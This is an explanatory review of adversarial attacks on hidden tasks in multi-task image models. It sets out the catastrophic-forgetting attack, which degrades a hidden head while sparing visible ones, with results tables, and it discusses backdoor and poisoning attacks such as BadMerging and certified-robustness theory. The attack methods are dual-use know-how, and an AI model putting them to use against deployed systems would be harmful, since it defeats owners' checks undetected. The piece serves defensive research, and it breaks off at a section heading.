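# Do defences built for known tasks protect hidden tasks?

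## What a hidden task is, and where the question comes from

A multi-task model is a machine-learning model that performs several tasks on the same input. For example, one network in a car can outline the road and detect pedestrians in the same camera image, and one face-recognition network can match a face to a name and estimate the person's age. Attackers can make such models fail, and researchers have proposed many defences. A defence usually assumes that the attacker targets a task the defender knows about. But the attacker may instead target a task that the attacker cannot see, or one that the defender never checks. A group of researchers in Japan raised the question in 2024 of whether a defence built for the known tasks also protects the others, and it remains open.

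### One backbone, several heads

The same group supplied a good example. Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*, describe a face-recognition gate at the entrance of a facility. The system works out who the visitor is and opens the door or keeps it shut. Visitors can see that much. The owner does not tell them that the system also estimates their gender and age, to collect statistics on who comes in. (Their other example is a phone that listens for voice commands and secretly estimates how many people live in the house.)

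Inside the gate, the photograph *x* first passes through the backbone, *B*, which all the model's tasks share. The backbone turns the photograph into a list of numbers called features, written *B(x)*. Each task has its own small part, called a head, which turns the features into an answer. The identity head computes *H*_id(*B(x)*), the age head computes *H*_age(*B(x)*), and the gender head works the same way. The developer typically trains all of this by minimising a weighted sum of the errors on every task, so the backbone learns features that are useful to every head. The design is appealing because tasks can benefit from each other's data. Its drawback is that a change to the photograph that shifts the features changes the input to every head.

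Training a good backbone is expensive, so many developers download a public one, leave it unchanged and train only the heads. A visitor who knows which backbone the developer chose can download the same file. Zhe and colleagues therefore assume an attacker who has the whole backbone, can at least query the identity head, and has data for the visible tasks. This attacker has no access to the age head, never sees its outputs and has no photographs labelled by age. This makes age estimation a hidden task and identification a visible one. The attacker need not be malicious. A visitor might want the door to open as usual but the age estimate to be wrong, for the sake of privacy.

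### Attacks at the time of use and attacks before it

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the stage at which the attacker acts.

An attacker who acts once the model is in use can make an adversarial example: an input with a slight change that causes the model to err. Write the change as δ, the correct answer as *y*, and the model's error as *L*. The attacker then solves

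maximise *L*(*F*(*x* + δ), *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where *F* is the model's output for the task under attack and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For photographs, ε often caps the change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 allows a shift of eight steps on a brightness scale that runs from 0 to 255.

The defender tries either to make the model answer correctly despite the change or to detect the altered input and reject it. Adversarial training takes the first approach. During training, the developer repeatedly makes adversarial examples against the model and trains it to label them correctly. Randomised smoothing takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, and can come with a mathematical guarantee for small changes. Formal verification proves that no change within the budget alters the answer, but it scales badly to large networks.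 Vassilev and colleagues count these as the three classes of defence that have held up, though they reduce accuracy, need more computing time, or both. The usual measure of success is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack.

The difficulty is that the error *L* in the formula is computed for a particular task. A developer who trains the gate adversarially in the usual way has to choose which heads and labels to compute it from. A task outside that choice is protected only as far as the defence for the chosen tasks happens to cover it too.

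Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or a shared model before the victim uses it. The attacker may want to ruin the model in general or to change its answers on a few chosen inputs. Defenders try to find and remove the bad samples before training, or change the training procedure so that a few bad samples have less effect.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. In the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, from 2017, the attacker put a small patch on some training images and relabelled them. The finished model classified ordinary images correctly but put any image with the patch into the class the attacker had chosen. An attacker who plants a backdoor by poisoning data acts during training and again when the model is used. Vassilev and colleagues say backdoors are the only attacks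 that need control at both stages. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the result the attacker wants.

Defenders can search the training data for samples that cluster oddly, inspect the finished model for signs of tampering, or try to reconstruct the trigger by looking for a pattern that reliably pushes images into one class. If they find something, they can prune or retrain the network. Most of these methods target image classifiers with a fixed trigger pattern. Trigger reconstruction also requires a list of classes to search, so the search would never include a class from somebody else's task.

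### Hidden from whom?

The literature uses "hidden" and similar terms for two different situations. In one, the attacker lacks access to the task. In the other, better called "unmonitored", the defender neither used the task to build the defence nor checks it afterwards. The first can occur without the second, as in the gate example. The gate's owner knows that the system estimates age, and may defend and test the age head carefully. The task is then hidden from the visitor but fully monitored.

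*Stealthy Multi-task Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies the reverse case, in which the attacker sees every task, picks one to damage and leaves the rest intact. The attacker maximises a weighted sum of the errors on all tasks, with a positive weight on the target and negative weights on the others, and adjusts the weights until the others are no worse off than before. One of the models tested labels the objects in indoor scenes, estimates distances and estimates the angles of surfaces. With a budget of 4/255, the automated version of the attack cut the labelling score from 46.56 to 18.33 out of 100, while the distance error fell from 40.57 to 37.45 and the angle error from 23.41 to 23.31. Guo and colleagues did not simulate a defender who watches only some tasks, but one who watched only distances and angles would have seen no decline in performance. They note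 that their task definitions and settings differ from those in the hidden-task work.

The best example of something close to both at once is a backdoor attack. *BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) studied model merging, in which a developer combines the weights of several models, each adapted to its own task, into one model that performs all the tasks. The attacker contributes one model, for example one that recognises the hundred everyday classes of CIFAR-100, a standard image collection. The attacker wants the merged model to label images containing a trigger as "Acura RL", a type of car, when it classifies cars, a task that another contributor supplies. The attacker has a few pictures of that car but does not know the other car classes, the other contributors' data or the merging method. Attack success rates still exceeded 90%. A developer who tests the contributed model on the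 task it came with has no particular reason to test it on cars.

The attacker can name one class of this task, so it is not quite hidden in the strict sense. In the models that Zhang and colleagues used, a text encoder that every contributor shares converts class names into numbers, and the model compares the image with those numbers. An attacker who knows the name of a class therefore has, in effect, one piece of the head.

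A third usage is best set aside. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) treats a backdoor as an extra task that the attacker adds to the model alongside its main one. That task is hidden, but it belongs to the attacker, so defenders don't want to protect it.

The distinction matters because a defence can pass one kind of test and fail the other. Suppose the gate's owner trains adversarially on identity, age and gender, and a visitor without access to the age head fails to disturb the age estimate. The defence may be strong, or the visitor may have failed only because they lacked the age head. Relying on the visitor's ignorance is risky in any case. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) describes attackers who can only query the shared features and who use them to infer whether a given task was part of the training. The attackers need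 samples from that task, so the method is better suited to confirming a suspicion about a secret task than to discovering one.

The problem changes when the defence leaves out the age head. Suppose both heads are linear, so that each computes a score by multiplying the features by a fixed list of weights, *w*_id or *w*_age. A change to the photograph that shifts the features by Δ moves the identity score by *w*_id·Δ and the age score by *w*_age·Δ. Training that keeps *w*_id·Δ near zero does not directly limit *w*_age·Δ. It may still help the age estimate if it happens to make the backbone steadier in all directions, but it may not have that effect.

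A defence could also stop an attacker who has the age head but fail against one who does not. Some defences mask gradients, which an attacker uses to work out how to change each pixel. Masking them at the heads could stop an attack that follows the age head's gradient. It would do nothing against the attack of Zhe and colleagues, which manipulates the backbone's features and does not use the age head. An attacker who has the age head could use that method too, so a defence that stopped only the gradient-following attack would have passed mainly because the test was weak.

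### The question of 2024

The idea of attacking one task through another is older than the gate. *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), a survey, discussed several ways to do this but ran no experiments. It suggested that an attacker might poison the data of one task to harm another, or plant backdoors through a public dataset for an auxiliary task. It also raised the question of how an attacker could use task A to craft an adversarial input against task B when A is easier to attack. Its example was a driving model that both describes the road and chooses the steering direction. An attacker who cannot work out how to change the steering directly might change how the road appears.

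Zhe and colleagues ran the experiment with adversarial examples on image classifiers and showed that the attack can work, but they did not test any defences. They end their conclusion by calling defence against such attacks a valuable topic and saying that whether defences for non-hidden tasks can work against attacks on a hidden one "remains a question that can be explored". They cite two works as examples of defences for non-hidden tasks.

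One is *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which reuses calculations that training performs anyway, so that adversarial training takes about as much computation as ordinary training. Its models are image classifiers with one task each. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, still includes the method in its comparisons.

The other work cited for defences that might carry over to a hidden task is a stranger choice, because the defences it studies fail on the visible task. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) showed that combining several weak defences does not produce a strong one. The defences fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. The paper distinguishes this from a static attacker, who uses existing methods and is unaware of any defence. The 2024 attack is static by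 this definition, because there was no defence to adapt to. A defence that an adaptive attacker can beat might still stop that attack, so the open question needs two answers, one for each kind of attacker.

Both cited works concern adversarial examples, not poisoning or backdoors, and their results do not necessarily carry over to those attacks. Adversarial training prepares a model for small changes to its inputs. A backdoor trigger can be a visible patch, well outside the budget ε, and the model responds to it because somebody trained it to. The defender's tools also differ. The question in the 2024 paper extends naturally to backdoors, but answering it for them requires separate evidence.

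### What could count as an answer

The most direct evidence would come from attacking a hidden task in a defended model and in an undefended copy, then comparing the damage. The 2024 experiment tested only the undefended case. A complete test would answer the question for the models, attacks and defences it included, but a defence that worked on faces might do little for another backbone.

A mathematical proof can cover even tasks that nobody has thought of yet. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (Nern, Georgi and colleagues, 2022) proves a bound on the error under attack that holds for any task a later user builds on the backbone, as long as the head is linear. But if the bound is loose, attacks could still do a great deal of damage.

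Experiments in neighbouring settings are far more numerous. Guo and colleagues also attacked multi-task models defended by adversarial training, but their attacker had access to every head. *MTL-UE* (2025) reports a poisoning test in which face photographs labelled for age, race and gender were altered so that models would learn nothing useful about selected tasks. Separate models for the remaining tasks learned as well as they did from clean data, but multi-task models got worse at every task, probably because the tasks share an encoder (another name for the backbone). Damage can therefore spread to tasks that nobody targeted, but this does not show that protection spreads in the same way.

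For backdoors, the model-merging experiments are closer to the hidden-task case, and Zhang and colleagues report that the existing defences they tested did not work. This is good evidence against those defences under model merging, but weaker evidence about a gate whose owner downloaded one backbone and trained the heads locally.

Surveys and official taxonomies mostly record how well defences protect the tasks they were built for. Vassilev and colleagues list many defences that looked sound until someone designed an attack against them, including 13 that a single research team circumvented. This evidence is most useful for ruling out defences, because there is little reason to trust a defence with a task that nobody checks if it cannot protect its own task from an adaptive attacker.

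## The experiment that attacked a hidden task

The usual way to make an adversarial example is to change the photograph so as to maximise the model's error. An attacker who cannot see the age head at the gate cannot calculate its error, so they need another goal. Researchers had found such goals before 2024, but the resulting attacks damaged every task at once. Zhe and colleagues wanted to damage the hidden task and leave the visible ones working, so that the gate would still open.

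### Older attacks damage every task

Zhe and colleagues compare their attack with three older ones. The first is the neural representation distortion method, or NRDM, which Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*. The attacker ignores the heads and looks for the change that moves the features as far as possible from their original values:

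maximise ‖*B*ₖ(*x* + δ) − *B*ₖ(*x*)‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where *B*ₖ is the output of one layer inside the backbone. The difference is zero at the start, so the attacker first adds some random noise. NRDM needs no labels and no knowledge of the task. Naseer and colleagues computed the changes on VGG-16, a public image classifier, and tried them on a separate system that finds objects in photographs. With a budget of 16 on the 0–255 brightness scale, that system's detection score fell from 53.78 to 5.16 out of 100.

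*Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction* (Lu, Jia and colleagues, 2019) introduced the second attack, dispersion reduction (DR). It minimises the standard deviation of the features to make them as uniform as possible, much as lowering the contrast of a photograph makes everything in it harder to recognise. The later layers of a network detect a pattern when their weights are large in the same places as the features. Flattening the features weakens that match, whatever task the pattern is used for. Lu and colleagues tested the attack on Google's commercial vision service, with 100 images per task and a budget of 16. They computed the changes on VGG-16, without needing to query Google's models. The service gave the altered image the same label as the original only 23% of the time and recognised 4.1% of the words.

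The third is the cross-task attack, in which the attacker makes an ordinary adversarial example against a visible task and hopes that the damage spreads to the hidden task through the shared backbone. This works best when the two tasks are closely related, but an attacker who does not know the hidden task cannot tell which visible task to pick. Zhe and colleagues therefore attacked each visible task in turn and averaged the results.

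None of these would suit the visitor at the gate, because each might spoil the age estimate but would probably also stop the system from recognising the visitor.

### Making a copy of the backbone forget

The new attack exploits catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose its ability to do one task when it trains further on others. The attack has three steps.

1. The attacker takes a copy of the backbone *B* and trains it further on the visible tasks only. The visible heads stay fixed during this training, so the copy has to produce features that those heads can still use. Nothing in the training preserves what the age head relied on. Call the retrained copy *B′*.
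2. The attacker passes the photograph *x* through the copy and records the features *B′(x)*. The identity head should still work well on these features. The age head, which the attacker has never seen, should do badly on them.
3. The gate still runs the original backbone, and the attacker cannot replace it. The attacker can only change the photograph, and so looks for a change that makes the original backbone produce the forgetful copy's features:

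minimise ‖*B*(*x* + δ) − *B′*(*x*)‖₂ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The search runs in small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates how the distance depends on every pixel and shifts each pixel slightly in the direction that reduces it. The attacker then trims any change that exceeds ε or takes a pixel outside the 0–255 range. (The paper's pseudocode adds the gradient where it should subtract it, which would increase the distance.)

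Training on other tasks reliably harms the hidden one, even though the attacker has no information about it. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*. They trained networks on an old task and then on a new one, and measured which changes to the weights would raise the old task's error fastest. Very few directions of change raise that error much, so a random update would almost always miss them. But nearly 10% of the new task's update fell along the most sensitive 0.06% of directions.

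For a well-trained old task, Peng and colleagues show that the rise in its error is approximately

½ × (alignment with sensitive directions) × (size of the update)² × (average effect of a random change)

In their experiments, the alignment term made forgetting roughly a thousand times worse than under a random update of the same size. The alignment appeared even when the old task was classifying images and the new one was judging the sentiment of text. They trace it to the weights left over from the old task, which confine both the sensitive directions and the later updates to the same small set of directions. The mathematical argument covers a simplified kind of deep network, and the networks in the experiments learned their tasks in sequence, whereas a multi-task model usually learns them together. Still, the result suggests that retraining can change the backbone in the directions the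 hidden task is most sensitive to, even without that task's data, because the backbone's weights carry the information about those directions.

Zhe and colleagues also checked directly whether their copies forgot the task left out of retraining. They took a model that judges five yes-or-no attributes of a face and retrained it on four of them at a time. To score each photograph on the omitted attribute, they multiplied the model's features by the weights of that attribute's head. Before retraining, the scores for "yes" and "no" photographs formed well-separated groups on either side of zero. Afterwards, both groups had moved towards zero, while the scores for the other attributes had changed little. The effect was strong for smiling but weak for lipstick.

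### Exaggerating the change

The weak effect on lipstick is a problem for the attacker, because copying the features of a backbone that has barely forgotten a task does little harm to that task. Zhe and colleagues therefore added a "delta" version of the attack. It starts from the shift that retraining caused in the features:

Δ = *B′*(*x*) − *B*(*x*)

The attacker then aims for a multiple of that shift:

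minimise ‖*B*(*x* + δ) − (*B*(*x*) + βΔ)‖₂ + γ*L*_visible(*x* + δ)

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is the original attack. With β = 20, the attacker aims twenty times as far in the same direction. The second term is a penalty to protect the visible tasks. *L*_visible is the error of the visible heads on the altered photograph, measured against the correct answers, and γ sets how heavily it counts. (The published formula has *x* in place of *x* + δ in the penalty. Taken literally, the penalty would then be a constant and have no effect.)

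A small example shows why exaggeration helps. Suppose a head outputs "yes" when its score is above zero, and a photograph scores 2. On the forgetful copy's features the score is 1.8, so the output is still "yes" and the original attack fails. The shift changed the score by −0.2, so a shift twenty times as large would change it by −4. If the attacker can reach these exaggerated features, the score becomes −2 and the output is a fairly confident "no". In practice, the budget ε may stop the attacker from reaching them.

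The attacker still has to choose β, γ and the length of the retraining without seeing the hidden task, so Zhe and colleagues judge the settings by their effect on the visible tasks. In their tests on clothing photographs, settings that did more damage to the hidden task also tended to do more damage to the visible ones. They choose the strongest setting at which no visible task loses more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. This limit is lenient for an attack that should go unnoticed, since the owner of a gate that misidentified one more visitor in ten would probably investigate. Raising γ helped because it protected the visible tasks and only slightly reduced the damage to the hidden one.

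### The results

The main experiment used two collections of photographs. CelebA contains celebrity faces, and its five tasks were to say whether the person is male, has wavy hair, wears lipstick, is smiling or has black hair. DeepFashion contains clothing, and its three tasks were to identify the garment's category (upper body, lower body or full body), sleeve type and neckline. Each model had a ResNet-18 backbone, a fairly small, very common image network, and one linear head per task. The model's owner trained on 90% of the data and the attacker had the other 10%. The budget was 8 on the 0–255 scale.

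Zhe and colleagues hid each task in turn. They gave NRDM and DR the real backbone instead of a substitute such as VGG-16, which makes the comparison fairer. The figures below are accuracies in per cent, for an attacker with full access to the visible heads. The delta version uses β = 20 and γ = 1. The "before" figure for the visible tasks is their average accuracy on unaltered photographs.

| Hidden task | No attack | Most damaging older attack | Forgetting attack | Delta version | Visible tasks: before → delta version |
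|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.66 | 59.27 (DR) | 89.16 | 37.44 | 88.6 → 99.76 |
| Wavy hair | 81.20 | 56.45 (NRDM) | 69.28 | 23.73 | 92.7 → 99.80 |
| Lipstick | 93.02 | 48.35 (DR) | 88.26 | 38.57 | 89.8 → 99.82 |
| Smiling | 92.11 | 49.18 (DR) | 49.17 | 30.59 | 90.0 → 99.82 |
| Black hair | 88.18 | 66.14 (NRDM) | 88.95 | 41.66 | 91.0 → 99.68 |
| Garment category | 81.83 | 19.60 (DR) | 49.20 | 18.88 | 78.3 → 93.15 |
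| Sleeve type | 85.70 | 44.30 (NRDM) | 62.90 | 17.70 | 76.4 → 96.00 |
| Neckline | 70.88 | 40.10 (NRDM) | 64.65 | 29.33 | 83.8 → 97.28 |

The original forgetting attack was unreliable. It roughly halved accuracy on the smiling task but had no effect on the black hair task. The delta version seriously damaged all eight tasks, while accuracy on the visible tasks stayed at 93% or more.

Zhe and colleagues say the new attack degrades the hidden task at least 20% more than older attacks do. If this means 20 percentage points, it holds for only four of the eight tasks: male, wavy hair, black hair and sleeve type. If it means that the loss of accuracy was at least 20% larger, it holds for seven. It doesn't hold on either reading for garment category, where DR reduced accuracy to 19.60% and the delta version reduced it to 18.88%.

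The clearer advantage is selectivity. The DR attack that ruined garment category also cut sleeve type to 52.25% and neckline to 42.60%. When the delta version attacked garment category, accuracy on those two visible tasks was 93.15%. The penalty seems to be important here. With β = 10 and no penalty, the attack brought garment category down to 16.00% but accuracy on the visible tasks fell to 36.16%. (β differs between the two runs, so the comparison does not isolate the penalty.)

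The delta version of the attack leaves accuracy on wavy hair at 23.73%, much worse than chance. If it had only erased the information about hair, the head would have been guessing between two answers and been right about half the time. Instead, the head must have tended to give the opposite of the correct answer, or else chosen the rarer answer for almost every photograph. The calculation with β = 20 would predict inverted answers, because the exaggerated shift pushes the score past zero. This matters to a visitor who wants privacy, because somebody who knew about the attack could reverse every answer and be right 76% of the time, not far below the model's normal 81%.

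The attack's advantage depended partly on the heads. With non-linear heads, the delta version did even more damage on faces, cutting accuracy on smiling to 11.39%. But when wavy hair was the hidden task, accuracy on the visible tasks fell by about ten points, to 82.96%. On clothing, the attack lost most of its lead over older attacks. Accuracy on sleeve type fell to 36.08%, against 37.05% under NRDM, and the cross-task attack damaged neckline accuracy more than the delta version (28.39% against 36.85%).

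Zhe and colleagues also tried an attacker who can query the visible heads but cannot inspect them. With linear heads, the delta version of this attack was weaker than before on four of the five face tasks. Accuracy on black hair, for example, fell only to 56.93%. On clothing, the attack worked about as well as before.

### Why did the visible tasks improve?

The attack was supposed to leave the visible tasks unharmed, but in the main experiment it greatly improved the model's accuracy on them. When sleeve type was hidden, average accuracy on the other two clothing tasks rose from 76.4% to 96.00%, an increase that needs explaining.

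Zhe and colleagues attribute the improvement to fresh training data. The attacker retrains the copy on the tenth of the data that the owner never used, so the copy may be better than the original at the visible tasks, and the altered photograph reproduces the copy's features. Fresh data could help a little, but the attacker has only a ninth as much data as the owner, so retraining on it seems unlikely to eliminate most of the errors.

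The penalty term probably contributes to the rise in visible accuracy. It favours changes that lead the visible heads to the correct answers, which the attacker supplies. In effect, the attacker makes an adversarial example that helps the model instead of hurting it. Needing the correct answers does not make the attack unrealistic, since visitors at a gate know who they are. But the penalty cannot explain the whole rise, because the original forgetting attack has no penalty and still raised visible accuracy in six of the eight cases. With sleeve type hidden, visible accuracy under that attack reached 99.63%.

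A likelier explanation is that the copy memorised the answers. Zhe and colleagues say that the attacker used the same tenth of the data for retraining and for making the altered photographs. If individual photographs served both purposes, the copy had already trained on the correct visible answers for the images in the test. Its features could then encode those answers, and the attack would transfer them to the original backbone. Memorisation would also explain why, with non-linear heads, the original attack always reached at least 99.98% on the visible face tasks, even though those tasks usually included wavy hair, which the undisturbed model gets right only 81% of the time.

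If this is right, the visible figures are too optimistic for photographs that the attacker has not trained on, such as new pictures from the gate's camera. The hidden figures are less suspect, because the attacker had no hidden labels to memorise. A better test would retrain on one set of photographs and attack another.

### What the experiment leaves open

The evidence comes from one small backbone and eight simple classification tasks. Zhe and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between runs, and they did not test face identification, the visible task in their example. They also altered image files directly, which is easier than controlling what a camera at an entrance records.

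The attacker's knowledge of the backbone is a larger assumption. The motivating case is a developer who downloads a public backbone and leaves it unchanged. But the explanation of the attack refers to a classifier trained on all its tasks, including the hidden one, and the description of the experiment does not mention freezing the backbone. The attacker may therefore have had a backbone that had learned the hidden task, whereas a public backbone would not have been trained on the gate's age estimates. A public backbone may still contain features useful for estimating age, and retraining on identities may destroy them, but this needs its own test. If the owner trains the backbone further after downloading it, the attacker's copy no longer matches, and Zhe and colleagues did not test how well the attack would then work.

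Each experiment also had only one hidden task, whereas the gate has two, age and gender. The attacker has no obvious way to choose between them, since retraining on identity alone could damage both. An attacker may not know that a hidden task exists, but one who suspects a particular task can check using the method in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, with as few as four samples of that task.

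No later published work seems to test the forgetting attack on a defended model either. Guo and colleagues tested adversarially trained models, but with a different attack. Other recent work considers attackers who have a public encoder and know little about what others build on it. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) aims to create adversarial examples that still work despite common defences, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) proposes a defence. The attacks in these papers are meant to work on any downstream task, so the papers do not test whether a defence can stop an attacker who spares the visible tasks.

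Of the three older attacks, NRDM is the one that has been tested against some defences. Naseer and colleagues tried cleaning the altered images before passing them to an object-detection system. At a budget of 8, the most effective method, a form of smoothing, raised the detection score from 22.75 to 32.21 but lowered the score on unaltered images from 53.78 to 42.79. Adversarial training looked much better in another of their tests. A classifier trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday pictures, scored 87.62% on ordinary images and 86.99% under NRDM. But that attacker had to compute the changes on a different network, and the classifier was tested on the same task it had been trained for. An attacker at the gate would have the backbone itself and would target a task that the training may have left out.

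## What theory says about protecting a task nobody checks

An attack can change the age estimate only by changing the features. If the attacker cannot move the features far enough, the age head gives the same answer, even if the gate's owner built the defence without age in mind. Nern and colleagues formalised this in two theorems about adversarial examples. The theorems show what a defence must achieve to protect a hidden task, and they help explain why a defence built for the visible tasks may not achieve it. The theory of backdoors is separate and less useful to the defender.

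### When an attack cannot change the answer

Suppose the age head sorts visitors into age groups. A linear head has a list of weights for each group, multiplies the features by each list to get a score, and outputs the group with the highest score. Say the group with weights *w*ᵢ wins on the unaltered photograph, and compare it with a rival group that has weights *w*ⱼ. The winner's lead is (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)·*B*(*x*). When the attacker adds δ to the photograph, the features shift by Δ = *B*(*x* + δ) − *B*(*x*), and the lead becomes

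(*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)·*B*(*x*) + (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)·Δ

The attacker needs the second term to be negative and large enough to cancel the lead. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so the attacker can reduce the lead by at most ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖ × ‖Δ‖. The winner therefore stays ahead if

‖Δ‖ < (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)·*B*(*x*) / ‖*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ‖

The right-hand side is the head's normalised margin, which is the distance from the photograph's features to the point where the rival group's score would overtake that of the current answer. By Theorem 2 of Nern and colleagues, if the inequality holds for every rival group and every change within the budget ε, no attack within that budget can change the answer on that photograph. For a yes-or-no head that has one list of weights *w* and answers by the sign of its score, the margin is |*w*·*B*(*x*)| / ‖*w*‖.

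The derivation makes no assumption about how the backbone was trained, what the head is for or what the attacker can see, so it applies to hidden tasks as well as visible ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A photograph that fails it may still be safe, because the attacker controls only the pixels and may be unable to push the features straight towards the boundary.

A model with two features shows how a defence can satisfy the condition for one task and not for another. Suppose a photograph's features are (2, 0.5). The sign of the first number determines the visible head's answer, and the sign of the second determines the hidden head's. One defence limits movement to 0.3 in the first number and 1.0 in the second. Another limits the total movement to 0.4 in any direction. The table gives the lowest score an attacker could produce for each head. It also includes a third head,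 whose score is the first number minus three times the second.

| Head | Score before the attack | Margin | Lowest score with limits of 0.3 and 1.0 | Lowest score with a limit of 0.4 in every direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible: first number | 2 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Hidden: second number | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Third head: first − 3 × second | 0.5 | 0.16 | −2.8 | −0.76 |

The uneven defence lets the attacker reverse the hidden head's answer. It still looks excellent to an owner who tests only the visible head, because that head keeps at least 85% of its score. The even defence is slightly worse for the visible task but protects both tasks.

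Limiting how far the features can move in every direction still does not protect every possible task. The third head has a margin of only 0.16, so a movement of 0.4 can flip its prediction. A defender who knows nothing about a hidden task can guarantee that the features will not move further than some distance, but cannot know whether that distance is short enough to protect the task.

### A score that needs no labels

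Theorem 2 concerns one photograph at a time. Theorem 1 concerns the average damage over many photographs, and it uses a quantity that Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score:

*S* = average over photographs *x* of the largest ‖*B*(*x* + δ) − *B*(*x*)‖ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The score is the average distance that an attacker can move the features. Calculating it takes the backbone and a collection of photographs, but no labels and no heads. The gate's owner could calculate it before deciding what the system will estimate. The theorem then gives a bound for any linear head:

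average error under attack − average ordinary error ≤ *K* × *C* × *S* + sampling term

*K* measures the size of the head's weights, and *C* is the fastest rate at which the error can change as the head's output changes. The proof uses the same idea as before. The features move by *S* on average, the head can magnify that movement by a factor of at most *K*, and the error measure can magnify the resulting change by a factor of at most *C*. The sampling term accounts for the owner measuring *S* on a limited number of photographs. These photographs should not have been used in training, because the proof requires a model that does not depend on the sample.

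Suppose the age head estimates age in years, and its error is the difference from the true age. Then *C* is 1 and *K* is the length of the head's weight vector. If *S* is 0.1 and *K* is 20, the first part of the bound is 20 × 1 × 0.1, or 2 years. With 10,000 photographs, errors of at most 100 years and a 5% chance that the bound fails, the sampling term adds about 1.4 years. An attack within the budget could then raise the average error by at most about 3.4 years. The owner could lower this figure by training the age head to use smaller weights, without changing the backbone.

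A low score means little by itself. If a developer divides all the features by ten, the score falls to a tenth, but the heads need weights ten times as large and the bound is no better. A backbone that produced the same features for every photograph would have a perfect score of zero and be useless. The theorem limits only how much an attack can add to the error, which may already be large without an attack.

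The larger practical difficulty is that the score depends on the change that moves the features furthest, which is hard to find for a large network. Nern and colleagues estimate the score with a gradient-based attack, but a better attack might move the features further, and the theorem's guarantee holds only for the true maximum. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead certifies the features themselves, then compares the certified limit with each task's decision threshold. In its tests, the paper derives guarantees this way for two tasks, classifying photographs and matching them to captions.

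The theorems also cover only linear heads. The same reasoning would work for a non-linear head if the defender knew how fast its scores could change, but that rate is hard to calculate for large networks. If a later developer retrains the backbone, the old score no longer describes it.

### How many directions does a defence constrain?

Adversarial training on the visible tasks penalises only movement that changes the visible heads' scores. Nern and colleagues do not calculate how much freedom this leaves for other movement, but elementary linear algebra gives a rough count, which is inferred rather than measured experimentally.

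A model like the face classifier of Zhe and colleagues has four visible yes-or-no tasks and one hidden one. Its backbone, a ResNet-18, normally produces 512 features, and each visible head has its own list of 512 weights, *w*₁ to *w*₄. A shift Δ in the features affects these heads only through the four numbers *w*₁·Δ to *w*₄·Δ. Training can push those numbers towards zero, but this constrains at most four directions. Any shift at right angles to all four lists leaves the visible scores unchanged, and such shifts span at least 508 of the 512 dimensions.

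What this means for the hidden head depends on its own list of weights, *w*ₕ. Split it into a part that the visible heads share and a remainder *v* at right angles to all of them:

*w*ₕ = *a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + *a*₃*w*₃ + *a*₄*w*₄ + *v*

If the defence keeps each visible score from moving by more than *t*, the hidden score can move by at most

(|*a*₁| + |*a*₂| + |*a*₃| + |*a*₄|) × *t* + ‖*v*‖ × ‖Δ‖

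The defence makes *t* small, which limits the shared part's effect on the hidden score, but it has no direct effect on ‖Δ‖, the overall movement of the features. If the hidden head's weights pointed in a random direction, the shared part would average 4/512 of their squared length, less than 1%. Almost all of the hidden score would then depend on movement that the training never penalised. Tasks on the same photographs are related, so the shared part is probably larger, but a defender who does not know the hidden task cannot tell by how much.

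The forgetting attack exploits the hundreds of unconstrained directions, which give it many ways to reduce performance on the hidden task while preserving performance on the visible ones.

The count also suggests that the choice of visible tasks matters. A head that picks one of *K* classes compares scores between classes, so it can constrain up to *K* − 1 directions. A gate that recognises 1,000 people could in principle constrain all 512 directions, but a direction that barely affects any comparison would get little protection. Adversarial training on identity might therefore protect the age estimate better than adversarial training on a few yes-or-no attributes.

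The argument about unconstrained directions has a close parallel in research on ordinary accuracy, without attacks. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) studies when a backbone trained on some tasks is useful for a new one. If the new task depends on a direction that none of the training tasks used, nothing in training leads the backbone to represent that direction, and transfer fails. The paper's guarantee for new tasks therefore requires training tasks diverse enough to cover the directions a new task may depend on.

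A real network may nevertheless be constrained far more than the count implies. The count assumes the attacker can choose Δ freely, but the attacker can change only the pixels. Every feature also depends on the same early layers, so if adversarial training makes those layers respond less to small changes in pixels, it may also steady directions that no visible head uses. Nern and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained a small network adversarially to estimate only the orientation of simple shapes, its sensitivity score fell from 23.8 to 2.29, and attacks also did less damage to heads for the shapes' size and position. Experiments are needed to show whether the same happens in larger models.

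### Training on many tasks to protect the next one

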